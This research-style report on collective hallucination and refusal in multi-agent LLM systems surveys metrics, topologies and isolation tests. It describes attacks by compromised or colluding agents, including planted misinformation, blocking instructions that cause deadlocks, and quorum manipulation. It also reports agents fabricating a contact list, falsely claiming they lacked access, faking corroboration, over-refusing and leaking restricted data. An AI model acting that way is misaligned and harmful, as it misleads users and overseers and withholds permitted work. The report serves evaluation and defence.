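# Collective hallucination and collective refusal as failures of multi-agent LLM systems: how to define them and measure them under attack

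## Agents, messages, hallucination and refusal: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An agent is a language model with its own instructions and context (the text it works from). Other participants can read or act on its outputs. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. Developers build such systems to divide up long jobs and let agents check one another's work.

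This report examines two failures of these systems. Collective hallucination occurs when interaction among agents leads the group to hold or deliver false or unsupported content. Collective refusal occurs when the system delivers nothing on legitimate tasks, either because refusals spread among agents or because one agent's refusal stops the rest.

Interaction between agents makes a system multi-agent, however many models it uses. *SoK*, a review by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts agents as separate participants even if they all run on the same model. It excludes a planner, critic and verifier that work inside a single participant. It also excludes repeated sampling from one model, such as taking five samples and holding a vote, even if the output looks similar to that of a multi-agent system.

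### One small system, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange between two agents that shows the whole cycle. The agents have to work out how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

Each agent first answers alone. One arrives at 225 by trial and error. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets the correct answer, 595. The surrounding software then copies each answer into the other agent's context and asks for an updated response. The agent that said 225 adopts the correct number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds, and changes its answer to 560. After one more exchange, both agents answer 595.

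Each cycle in which the agents read their inputs and produce an output is a round. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, writes the step as a formula. At round $t$, agent $i$ produces

$$y_i^{(t)} = f_i(x, C_i^{(t)}, \theta_i),$$

where $x$ is the question, $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's own model and settings, and the context $C_i^{(t)}$ collects what the agent's neighbours wrote in round $t-1$. Here everyone updates at once, so a claim moves at most one link per round. Other designs let agents speak in turn. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, ran four agents in sequence for 15 rounds, and a message from the first speaker could shape three more messages before the round was over. "After five rounds" can thus mean quite different amounts of exposure in two experiments.

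The aggregator turns the agents' outputs into one answer. It may be a vote, a judge or a final agent that writes the answer. Li and colleagues give two rules for scoring a group. Under the average rule, the score is the share of agents whose final decision is correct. Under the majority rule, it is 1 if more than half are correct and 0 otherwise. For example, if three agents in a group of five are correct, the average score is 0.6 and the majority score is 1. If one of those three switches to a wrong decision, the scores fall to 0.4 and 0. A tester who records only the delivered answer would see the system go from right to wrong, but not that only one agent had changed its decision.

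### The same agents as a chain, ring, star and full network

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. The table shows four ways to arrange an illustrative group of six agents with two-way links. Each agent's model and instructions stay the same in all four.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages | Links | Longest distance between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
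| Chain | Each agent with the one before and the one after | 5 | 5 |
| Ring | As in the chain, with the two ends joined | 6 | 3 |
| Star | One hub with each of the other five | 5 | 2 |
| Fully connected | Every agent with every other | 15 | 1 |

If all agents update at once, a claim that starts at one end of the chain needs five rounds to reach the other end. Four agents rewrite it on the way, and any of them may correct it or drop it. In the star, whatever the hub writes reaches everyone in one round, while a claim from an outer agent has to pass through the hub. Full connection removes the intermediaries and gives every agent five messages to compare, so a lone false claim arrives with four other messages that may contradict it. Where the false claim starts matters as much as the shape, particularly when it comes from a compromised agent. An agent is compromised if an adversary controls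 its instructions, inputs or outputs. All other agents are called honest, whether or not their answers are right.

### Hallucination in a single model

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" in two senses. In translation and summarisation, it came to mean text that the source document did not support, even if the text was true. In open question answering, it now usually means a fluent statement that is false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two senses conflict. The context states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the context, so it is a hallucination only in the first sense.

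They require the evaluator to specify three things before labelling anything: the reference against which claims count as true, the part of it available to the model, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The evaluator then labels each claim in an output true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, the model names a capital for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. This claim is false because a retrieved document states that Freedonia has no capital. The model also gives Freedonia two million inhabitants. This claim is unknown because the reference does not establish whether it is true, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. The paper is a position paper in preprint, so it proposes a way to classify claims but reports no measurements.

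*Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a 2025 survey, counts even a correct statement as a hallucination when no training example supports it, on the ground that the model's reasoning failed either way. If an answer makes ten claims, and the reference confirms seven, contradicts one and leaves two open, the hallucination rate is 10% when only false claims count and 30% when all unsupported claims count. A test should record contradicted claims separately from those the reference leaves open, because a single rate doesn't show how many there were of each.

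Many evaluations also separate factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied context or instructions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this division and notes that string matching can reject a valid answer because the list of accepted answers doesn't include that variant.

The distinction between faithfulness to context and factual accuracy is harder to apply with several agents, because each agent's context now includes other agents' messages. An agent that repeats a neighbour's false claim is faithful to its context but wrong about the world. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, a multi-agent test therefore needs a conflict policy under which a neighbour's assertion never counts as the reference. Without one, the test could count the spread of a falsehood as faithfulness.

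### Refusal in a single model

An agent can fail to answer for four different reasons. The illustrative examples below concern one agent with access to a folder of supplier contracts.

| Outcome | What distinguishes it | Example | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | The agent may not fulfil the request | It declines to forge a signature | No |
| Over-refusal | The agent is able and permitted to fulfil the request, and declines | The contract states its end date, but the agent declines to give "legal advice" | Yes |
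| Abstention | The available evidence does not support an answer | The contract has no end date, and the agent reports that it cannot tell | No |
| Technical failure | The agent never declined anything | The request times out and the reply is empty | Yes, but not one of judgement |

The tester has to decide in advance which items are answerable, because wording alone doesn't distinguish a proper abstention from an over-refusal. For example, "I cannot determine the end date" is a proper abstention if the contract doesn't give one, but an over-refusal if the date is on page one.

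*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a preprint, labels its items in this way. On its 50 items, an instruction to abstain reduced hallucination to 0% for two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. But the same models also abstained on 10% of the items they could have answered, and these replies are over-refusals as defined above. Because the set is small and the models are now old, the existence of this trade-off matters more than its size.

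The preprint's second test could not have revealed that drawback, because abstention is the correct response to all 100 of its questions, which come without supporting context. A program that abstained on everything would score 100%. The hallucination measure in *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has a related limitation. It labels a cautious answer as "no hallucination", so needless caution gets the same mark as a correct reply.

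### Two ways to fail the same task

A system can fail a legitimate task by delivering something false or by delivering nothing. A system evaluated on only one of these failures can reduce it to zero by increasing the other. At the extreme, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Their main argument is that most benchmarks create the opposite pressure by rewarding guesses. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They asked an open-source model to give Kalai's birthday only if known, and it produced three different wrong dates in three attempts. Penalizing wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points and a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing raises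 the expected score only when $p > c/(1+c)$. This threshold is zero without a penalty and one half with a penalty of one point.

Training can move a model along the same scale. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), also a preprint, the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards reduced incorrect responses without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

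In a group, one agent's abstention can also help another agent's false answer become the group's answer. In a hypothetical group of five, two agents give the same false date, one gives the correct date and two abstain. An aggregator that counts only the dates returns the false one, by two votes to one. An aggregator that requires three of the five agents to agree returns nothing. The messages are identical in both cases, so the voting rule determines which failure the user sees. An adversary can aim for either failure, by planting falsehoods or by blocking agents and suppressing useful coordination. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists blocking and suppression among the threats to communication between agents.

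### From debate to NetSafe

Early researchers on debate between agents expected interaction to remove errors. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. Accuracy on biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0% for a single agent to 73.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it rose from 63.9% to 71.1%, with a margin of nearly five points either way on each figure. In some cases, the group reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one.

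It is harder to tell how much of this came from the exchange of messages. In arithmetic, debate scored 81.8% and a majority vote without discussion scored 69.0%, so the discussion itself seems to have helped there. For the factual tasks, Du and colleagues compared debate with a single agent and with an agent that criticised its own answer, but did not report results for a majority vote. They also observed that agents tended to disagree about uncertain facts and then leave them out, so part of the gain in factuality came from making fewer claims.

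Later results on whether interaction corrects errors are mixed. Li and colleagues split the necessary facts among four agents and found that discussion raised accuracy from 0.011 to 0.200, but single agents that held all the facts reached 0.433.

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked how far one compromised agent could mislead the others, and how this depended on network topology. They introduced the term "agent hallucination" for misinformation that starts with one agent, spreads to the rest and misleads the whole system. The peer-reviewed version (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue.

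The main experiment used six agents running GPT-4o-mini, one of which was instructed to argue for wrong answers. Each agent first answered alone, then repeatedly revised its answer after reading its previous response and its neighbours' answers and reasons, for ten turns in all. On 153 true-or-false statements, the accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95.03% to 66.80% in the star topology and from 93.46% to 84.18% in the chain. The honest agents also influenced the compromised one, whose accuracy on the same statements rose by an average of 36.2 points in the second turn in the three topologies for which the 2024 version traces individual agents. The average relative decline in accuracy across topologies was 18.2% on the factual statements, but only 3.2% on multi-step mathematical reasoning.

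Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but their figures only partly support this. The fully connected network ranked second on the factual statements, at 80.39%, and first on the mathematics.

The star's reported network efficiency (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by their distance) is 0.833, but a plain six-agent star has an efficiency of 0.667. The published values fit a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring, with the compromised agent at the hub. In the chain, the compromised agent was at one end. Comparing the star with the chain therefore doesn't separate the effect of the network's shape from that of the attacker's position. If the star did include this ring, one in three of the messages reaching each outer agent came from the attacker, compared with one in five in the fully connected network. This may explain why the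 fully connected network held up better.

The evidence is also limited to planted misinformation, although the definition of agent hallucination includes errors that arise on their own. The accuracy score gives one point for a match with the correct answer and zero for anything else, so an honest agent that had stopped answering would have scored the same as one that had come to believe the attacker.

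## Deciding whether a failure belongs to the system or to one agent

When a group of agents gives a false answer, any one of them might have given the same answer alone. A tester therefore has to first check whether the failure persists when the agents are disconnected. A system-level failure is a failure of the group's output or state that depends on how the agents are connected or combined. If disconnected agents fail just as often and as badly, the failure belongs to the individual agents.

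An isolation comparison runs the same agents on the same tasks with and without their connections. Suppose that five connected agents give a false answer by vote on 18 of 100 tasks. If the same vote among disconnected agents is wrong on 17 tasks, the messages made no detectable difference. If it is wrong on 6, the messages tripled the failure rate, and if it is wrong on 30, they corrected errors. If it is never wrong, the failure may depend entirely on the messages, although 100 tasks without a failure are still compatible with an underlying failure rate as high as about 3%.

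Testing an agent disconnected from the others only works if it could in principle do the task alone. Li and colleagues' agents rarely could, because each held only some of the necessary facts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) contains 488 scenarios that no agent can complete alone. Disconnecting the agents would make every run fail, so the tester has to keep the link and change something about it.

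Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company workflow in which an agent reports an incident to a reviewing agent and wrongly blames an outside vendor. The reviewer can open the evidence before publishing a cause. It blamed the vendor in 1.7% of 120 runs when the report came from an intern, and in 20.0% when the same claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. A follow-up varied title and power separately. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the reporting agent had power over the reviewer, while the title alone did not raise it. With only 12 runs per condition, the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

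### Four roles of interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. One is the inherited effect, which remains largely unchanged when the relation between the agents is removed. The paper gives no example, but in two hypothetical cases five agents running on the same model would fail whether or not they exchanged messages. In the first, the model's training data predate a change in a tax threshold, so all five agents state the old figure. In the second, the model treats every contract as a request for legal advice, so all five decline to summarise one.

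An interaction-amplified effect can occur without interaction, but interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, describes an episode that fits this description. It took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file named after it. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

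A single model can invent a list on its own, but here the shared file spread the invented list and made it last. Blocking only the messages between agents would have left the file in place, so an isolation comparison has to remove shared storage as well.

False content can also stop work in this way. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that could retrieve web pages with a script but reported that it had no access because its built-in browser was switched off. They found that one agent's false report of this kind leads to a consensus across the system that suppresses further attempts. They document which failures occur but make no claim about how often.

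A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps are combined. *Lying with Truths*, one of the works that Yang and colleagues review, shows that individually truthful reports can lead a group to a false belief. A filter that checked each message for false statements would let them all through. Ma and colleagues measured the same pattern in compensation payments. Several customer-service agents could each pay up to an individual limit, and their combined payments exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs.

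Stoppages can be composed too, for example when agent A waits for B, B waits for C and C waits for A. *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that creates such loops. The attack, as described, plants blocking instructions in the agents' prompts, and an agent with such an instruction might stop even when alone. The paper reports no run with the agents disconnected, so its success rates don't show whether the loop or the instruction caused the stoppages.

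A structurally multi-agent effect involves a property that exists only between agents. Yang and colleagues list collusion, coalition forming and manipulation of a quorum (the number of agents that must take part or agree). For example, if a system publishes a report only when four of five agents approve, two compromised agents can block every report by withholding approval. If three approvals are enough, three agents that secretly coordinate can publish a falsehood. Disconnecting the agents and dropping the vote would remove the quorum and leave nothing to measure, so the tester has to keep the vote and vary something else, such as how many agents the adversary controls.

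Researchers seldom run the comparison that their claim needs. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 examined inherited or amplified effects, but only six compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six works, some of them among the 21, examined at least one failure with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, but only 12 of the 36 included a comparison focused on the relation between agents. The other works may show that an attack succeeds against a particular system, but they don't show what interaction between agents contributed.

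### When a change counts as a security failure

Even when a change in accuracy, agreement or behaviour depends on interaction between agents, Yang and colleagues count it as a security failure only if it violates a stated protected property or boundary. If an attack lowers a group's accuracy from 90% to 84%, that is a performance result unless the tester has stated a guarantee that the drop breaks. For hallucination, the guarantee might be that one compromised agent cannot make the system deliver a claim that the source documents contradict. For refusal, it might be that the system still produces a result for a permitted task when one agent declines.

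Ma and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. A risk specification is a pair

$$r = (o_r, \phi_r),$$

where $o_r$ is the operation that the agents carry out and $\phi_r$ is the property that it has to preserve. Given the record of a run, $\tau$, and the relevant policies, permissions and source facts, $K$, the value of $\phi_r(\tau, K)$ is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. If the evidence is insufficient, the case stays unassessed.

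To call a violation an interaction failure, they also require evidence from particular steps in the record showing where the agents interacted and how that interaction introduced, amplified, authorised or preserved the violation. Including "preserved" makes this broader than the isolation comparison, because an agent that passes on another agent's error contributes to an interaction failure even if the other agent would have made the same error alone.

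Yang and colleagues group the possible consequences into seven risk families, which can overlap in a single run. The two right-hand columns below apply their definitions to the failures examined here. Yang and colleagues discuss contagious blocking but not refusal as such.

| Risk family | What goes wrong | Collective hallucination | Collective refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | Adversarial influence escapes the agent or context it entered and remains effective elsewhere | Yes, if a planted falsehood spreads | Yes, if blocking spreads |
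| Loss of independence | Agents expected to supply independent evidence depend on one another or on a common source | Yes, if repetitions count as confirmations | Not usually |
| Collective-decision integrity failure | Adversarial influence changes a protected vote, consensus or other group decision | Yes, if a false claim wins | Yes, if withheld votes prevent a decision |
| Trajectory and goal integrity failure | Interaction redirects a protected objective beyond an authorised boundary | Not by itself | Not by itself |
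| Cross-principal confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches an unauthorised party | No | No |
| Transitive authorisation failure | Instructions or delegated authority take effect outside their original purpose or scope | No | No |
| Availability and resource-isolation failure | One adversarial path degrades the service available to other agents | No | Yes, this is the closest match |

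The families fit attacks better than accidents. Loss of independence can arise from a shared model without any collusion, so it covers some accidental hallucinations. But the definition of an availability failure refers to an adversarial path, so a collective refusal that nobody provoked does not clearly fit any family. Yang and colleagues also name only one study, on contagious blocking, as direct evidence of availability failures.

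### Agreement without contact

Agents that agree on a falsehood may never have influenced one another. As an illustration, take five agents that answer yes/no questions and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong on the same question is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

Five agents that never exchange messages can still be wrong together. If each answers 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, and all five are wrong on about one question in 3,000. If they err on exactly the same questions, both rates are 20%. Agreement on a falsehood therefore does not prove that it spread from one agent to another.

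The same figures show why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the connected group is wrong on 20% of questions, so it looks no worse than a single agent. If the agents' errors are independent when they are disconnected, the messages have more than tripled the vote's failure rate, but if their errors are identical, the messages have not changed it. Yang and colleagues recommend a matched single-agent run for failures that a single agent can also show. For a system that votes, the tester also needs to run the disconnected group with its vote intact.

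Real models probably lie between the two extremes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Using different models may therefore reduce shared errors, but it cannot be relied on to make the models' errors independent.

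Agents can also share a source. Ma and colleagues define the risk of false corroboration from shared provenance, in which a group counts documents with one origin as independent evidence, but they did not test it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a related case in their recordings. A lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and submitted its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The lead agent had opened none of the sites, so it was relying on one agent's account of them.

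Whether a shared error is inherited from the individual agents or structurally multi-agent depends on the property being protected. If the property is that the final answer is correct, five agents making the same error is an inherited failure, because one agent would have been wrong just as often. If the property is that three agents have confirmed a claim independently, the same errors are a structurally multi-agent failure, because a single agent has no equivalent way to fail.

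### Failures inside the workflow and failures that reach the user

A falsehood can circulate among agents and still be corrected before delivery. For each run, Ma and colleagues therefore record whether the specified failure could arise, whether an intermediate step went wrong, whether the failure occurred, whether a later step stopped it, whether it reached the final decision or an outside party, and whether the agents completed their task. Their preprint analyses 1,158 runs across five workflows, each tested with ten models.

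In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support a customer discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. The agents then pass this information through a series of documents. The table shows how often they misstated the decision's status in each document. The totals vary because some runs did not produce every document.

| Document | Misstated the decision |
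|---|---|
| Deal summary | 3 of 146 (2.1%) |
| Customer database | 43 of 150 (28.7%) |
| Sales forecast | 38 of 150 (25.3%) |
| Draft email | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| Final email | 25 of 100 (25.0%) |
| Deal summary, second pass | 38 of 96 (39.6%) |

The first deal summary rarely reported a false decision, but in 137 of 146 cases it misrepresented how firmly established the information was, for instance by omitting that the manager was giving a personal view. The false decision most often first appeared in the database's status field. The second deal summary was wrong in almost two out of five cases. This is consistent with the agents copying from a corrupted record, but fewer runs produced a second summary, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

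Incorrect information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and the workflow caught it before it reached the customer in 60 of them. In 38 of 150 runs, counted separately, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The counts have different bases, so subtracting 60 from 96 does not give the number of false emails.

Other workflows stopped a much larger or much smaller share of failures from spreading. In one, a specialist agent could disclose restricted personnel data to a second agent, which passed on 70 of 73 disclosures to the person who had asked. In another, the system sent a contract to a reviewer without the necessary policy documents in 149 of 240 runs, but only 6 runs completed the whole chain of failures through to approval. A tester could report a failure rate of 62.1% or 2.5% from the same runs, depending on whether they counted misrouted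 reviews or completed chains. The misrouting still mattered, because it was associated with poorer detection of the contract's decisive problem.

In the compensation workflow, by contrast, the customer could receive satisfactory service even when the payments exceeded the cap. A test that checked only whether the agents completed the task would have missed this failure. Collective hallucination likewise needs separate counts of how often a stated share of honest agents holds a false claim and how often the system delivers one.

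A record of the steps shows the step at which a failure first appeared, but doesn't prove that the step caused it. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replaying the run under controlled conditions or by removing part of the path. Ma and colleagues did something similar, repairing the suspected step and running the workflow again. In the personnel workflow, they passed the requester's permissions along with the request. Unauthorised disclosures occurred in 70 of 90 original runs but in none of 20 new ones, and the agents in the new runs still answered every request.

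This supports the diagnosis that the handoff was at fault, but the new runs used only one model. The original disclosure rates ranged from 11.1% to 100% across models. At the lowest rate, 20 runs without a disclosure would happen by chance about one time in ten.

### Where other classifications draw the line

Zhou and colleagues attacked a system that answers questions about images, with one coordinating agent and six specialists, and sorted its failures by how many agents were wrong. A local error is confined to one agent, while in a systemic error several agents give the same wrong output or wrong outputs consistent with one another. Systemic errors made up 58.8% of failures when the attack altered the images and text that the system received, 58.4% when it targeted the agents' reasoning, and 49.8% when it targeted their communication. Irregular failures made up less than 2% for each type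 of attack.

They interpret systemic errors as coordinated failures, but the altered inputs entered the system before the agents had coordinated. Several agents may each have misread the same picture. The systemic share was also lowest when the attack targeted communication. The label identifies cases where several agents were wrong together, but explaining why would require a run with the agents disconnected. The definition also refers to wrong outputs, so it doesn't obviously cover a group that produces nothing.

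Reid and colleagues distinguish failures by mechanism. For systems run by a single organisation, they separate miscoordination, in which cooperating agents misunderstand each other or mishandle a handoff, from propagation and contagion, in which an error, belief, instruction or piece of sensitive data spreads between agents. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The mistake arises in the exchange between the agents, so it resembles a composition-induced effect. A cascade that begins with one agent's error is closer to an amplified effect.

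The division works less well for false consensus, which Reid and colleagues place under propagation. They write that it can arise because agents conform to the apparent majority or because they share a model and make the same mistake. In the second case, nothing passes between the agents, as in the five-agent example above. An isolation comparison would separate the two cases, which need different remedies. Hiding the agents' first answers from one another can reduce conformity, but it cannot help if they all start out wrong for the same reason.

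Shekkizhar and colleagues describe MAST, the taxonomy from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (NeurIPS, 2025), as organised by pipeline stage and focused on cooperative agents. Knowing the stage helps a developer find what to repair, but it doesn't show whether the failure belongs to the system, because an agent working alone could make some of the same mistakes at the same stage. Ma and colleagues used a model to audit 100 runs from the collection associated with MAST, and the audit produced 29 reported problems. In a recurring pattern, a later agent treated an earlier agent's error or uncertainty as established fact. This pattern requires a handoff between agents, whichever stage it occurs in.

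Shekkizhar and colleagues classify failures by the part of the interaction that broke down: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, or acting faithfully for the person or organisation the agent represents. They derived 20 failure types from about 2,500 runs, using automated labels that people partly checked. They excluded general flaws of the underlying models.

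The isolation comparison can misclassify one of these types. A lead agent stated that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent, which it had never contacted, held the document. The lead agent would make the same false statement if the two were disconnected, so the comparison would classify the failure as inherited, even though the lead agent could have avoided it by using a connection it already had. A useful test here is to prompt the lead agent to contact the other agent and see whether the error disappears. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents tended to contact other agents when the task named the documents those agents held, and tended not to when the task did not state what was missing.

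## Defining collective hallucination so that it can be counted

Two testers can examine the same run and disagree about whether the group hallucinated if they marked different kinds of claims, included different agents, or set different limits on how much false content counts as a failure. A tester should therefore settle all three choices before the first run.

### From messages to claims

A single message often mixes true and false statements. Evaluators therefore split it into atomic claims, each small enough to check separately. For example, "the contract began in March 2024 and ends in May 2027" contains two. They then mark each claim true, false or unsupported (the label that Liu and colleagues call "unknown"). Jamshidi defines the hallucination rate of agent $i$ in round $t$ as

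$$H_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|K_i^{(t)}|} \sum_{k \in K_i^{(t)}} h(k),$$

where $K_i^{(t)}$ is the set of claims in the agent's output, and $h(k)$ is 1 for a marked claim and 0 for any other.

The hallucination rate depends on which claims count as hallucinations. Jamshidi counts a claim only if it is "unsupported and incorrect". The experiments used 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. The agents' answers contained 85,022 claims, of which 5,540 were labelled hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The rate is 6.5% if only the hallucinated claims count and 9.1% if the unverifiable ones count too. Including the unverifiable claims therefore raises the rate by about 40%, while Jamshidi's proposed defence lowers it by 39%.

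A hallucination rate that includes unsupported claims depends partly on what the reference contains. If the evaluator's search misses a document, a true claim may be counted as unsupported even though the agent made no error.

An agent can lower its rate of false claims by adding trivial true ones. If one of its four claims is false, its rate is 25%, but adding four trivial true claims reduces it to 12.5%. A group's rate also depends on the method of averaging. If one agent makes a single false claim and another makes nine true ones, the mean of their rates is 50%, but the rate over all ten claims is 10%. An agent that makes no claims has no rate, because the denominator is zero. Recording its rate as zero would make a group that refuses to answer look truthful, so a tester should report how many agents made any claims.

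The rate also gives every false claim the same weight, whether it concerns a middle name or a drug dose. Some evaluations use a graded score instead, such as the misinformation toxicity score used to evaluate ARGUS, a defence against misinformation.

### Which agents to include

Suppose, for example, that a group of six agents, one of them compromised, has to find a contract's end date. Each agent's final message contains five claims. All five of the compromised agent's claims are false, including the end date. Two of the five honest agents repeat the false date, but their other claims are true. The other three honest agents make only true claims. The aggregator returns the correct date.

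Jamshidi counts an attack as successful if the mean rate over all $N$ agents in the final round $T$ exceeds a tolerance threshold $\delta$, the highest rate that the tester is willing to accept:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i^{(T)} > \delta.$$

In the example, the attacker's rate is 100%, the two misled agents have rates of 20% each, and the other three have rates of zero. The mean is 23.3% across all six agents but 8% across the five honest ones. With a tolerance of 10%, the attack therefore succeeds only if the mean includes the attacker.

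The first count includes the attacker's own output. An attacker that controls one agent of six and makes it assert only falsehoods adds 16.7 percentage points to the mean, even if every other agent ignores it. If the tolerance is lower than that, the attacker can succeed without misleading any other agent. In Jamshidi's results for a coordinated attack by two agents, injected claims made up 8.3% of all claims, and the hallucination rate without a defence was 9.7%. If the rate includes the injected claims, most of it could be the attackers' own output.

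Counting only honest agents removes this problem. The tester should still record how much false content the attacker sent, but as a measure of the attack's strength rather than its effect.

### A mean rate, a shared claim or a false answer

A mean rate measures how much false content the agents produce, but not whether they share it. If five honest agents each make a different false claim, the mean rate may be high even though no two agents agree on a falsehood. Prevalence is the share of agents that assert one specific false claim. If two of five honest agents repeat an attacker's false claim, its prevalence is 40% among the honest agents, or 50% if the attacker is counted. The outcome criterion is met if the system delivers a false answer, whatever the individual agents claimed.

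| Criterion | Honest agents only | All six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean claim rate above 10% | 8%: no failure | 23.3%: failure |
| At least half assert the false date | 40%: no failure | 50%: failure |
| System delivers a false answer | No failure | No failure |

With a lower prevalence threshold, such as one third, the run would be a failure even if only the honest agents were included. Whatever the threshold, the isolation comparison requires counting the disconnected group in the same way.

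To measure prevalence, the tester has to decide when an agent holds a claim. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, call this "adoption" and recognise two forms. In the first, the agent's output states or logically implies the claim. In the second, the agent's conclusion or action depends on the claim. For example, an agent that writes code for the wrong version of a software library has adopted a false claim about the version, even if it never names the version. A text search for the claim would miss this agent, and would wrongly count one that quotes the claim in order to reject it.

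Xie and colleagues call the result a false consensus only if prevalence stays above a preset threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. This excludes an error that most agents repeat once and then drop. However, their measure averages over tasks or repeated runs, so a prevalence of 50% could mean that half the agents adopted the claim in every run, or that all of them did in half the runs and none did in the rest. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by applying the threshold to each run and reporting the share of runs that crossed it.

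### When agreement is a warning sign

Consensus entropy measures how widely the agents' answers are spread:

$$H_{\text{cons}}^{(t)} = -\sum_y p^{(t)}(y)\log p^{(t)}(y),$$

where $p^{(t)}(y)$ is the share of agents that give answer $y$ in round $t$. It is zero when all agents give the same answer and highest when every agent gives a different one. The table shows illustrative values for five honest agents, using natural logarithms.

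| Final answers | Entropy | Agents with a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five give the correct date | 0 | 0% |
| All five give the same false date | 0 | 100% |
| Three give the correct date, two the same false date | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two give the correct date, three the same false date | 0.67 | 60% |
| Each gives a different false date | 1.61 | 100% |

Low entropy together with a high rate of false answers indicates false consensus. Jamshidi calls this pattern "diversity collapse". Both measures are needed because entropy measures only agreement, which may be on a correct answer, and the hallucination rate is the same whether five agents give the same false date or five different false dates.

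Entropy and the claim-level rate have to be measured on the same content. Suppose five agents agree on the correct date, but each gives a different false reason for it. Entropy over the dates would be zero and the claim-level rate could be high, even though the agents share no false claim. The evaluator also has to group answers by meaning. Otherwise "31 May" and "the last day of May" count as different answers, and the entropy is too high.

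Jamshidi's averages do not show the pattern clearly. Without a defence, entropy was 0.17 in clean runs, 0.28 under the coordinated attack, 0.62 when one agent planted false claims, and 0.70 when the attack corrupted the component that verifies claims. The hallucination rate rose in the same order, from 1.8% to 16.4%, so on average the more harmful attacks produced more disagreement. Some questions may still have ended in false consensus, so a tester should compute both measures for each question before averaging. The evidence also comes from a single preprint, in which low entropy usually accompanied correct answers.

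### Weighting claims by confidence

A false claim that an agent states firmly may mislead others more than one it offers as a guess. Jamshidi therefore defines a second rate in which each claim counts in proportion to the agent's confidence $c_{i,k}^{(t)}$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$H_{i,\text{conf}}^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_k c_{i,k}^{(t)}\,h(k)}{\sum_k c_{i,k}^{(t)}}.$$

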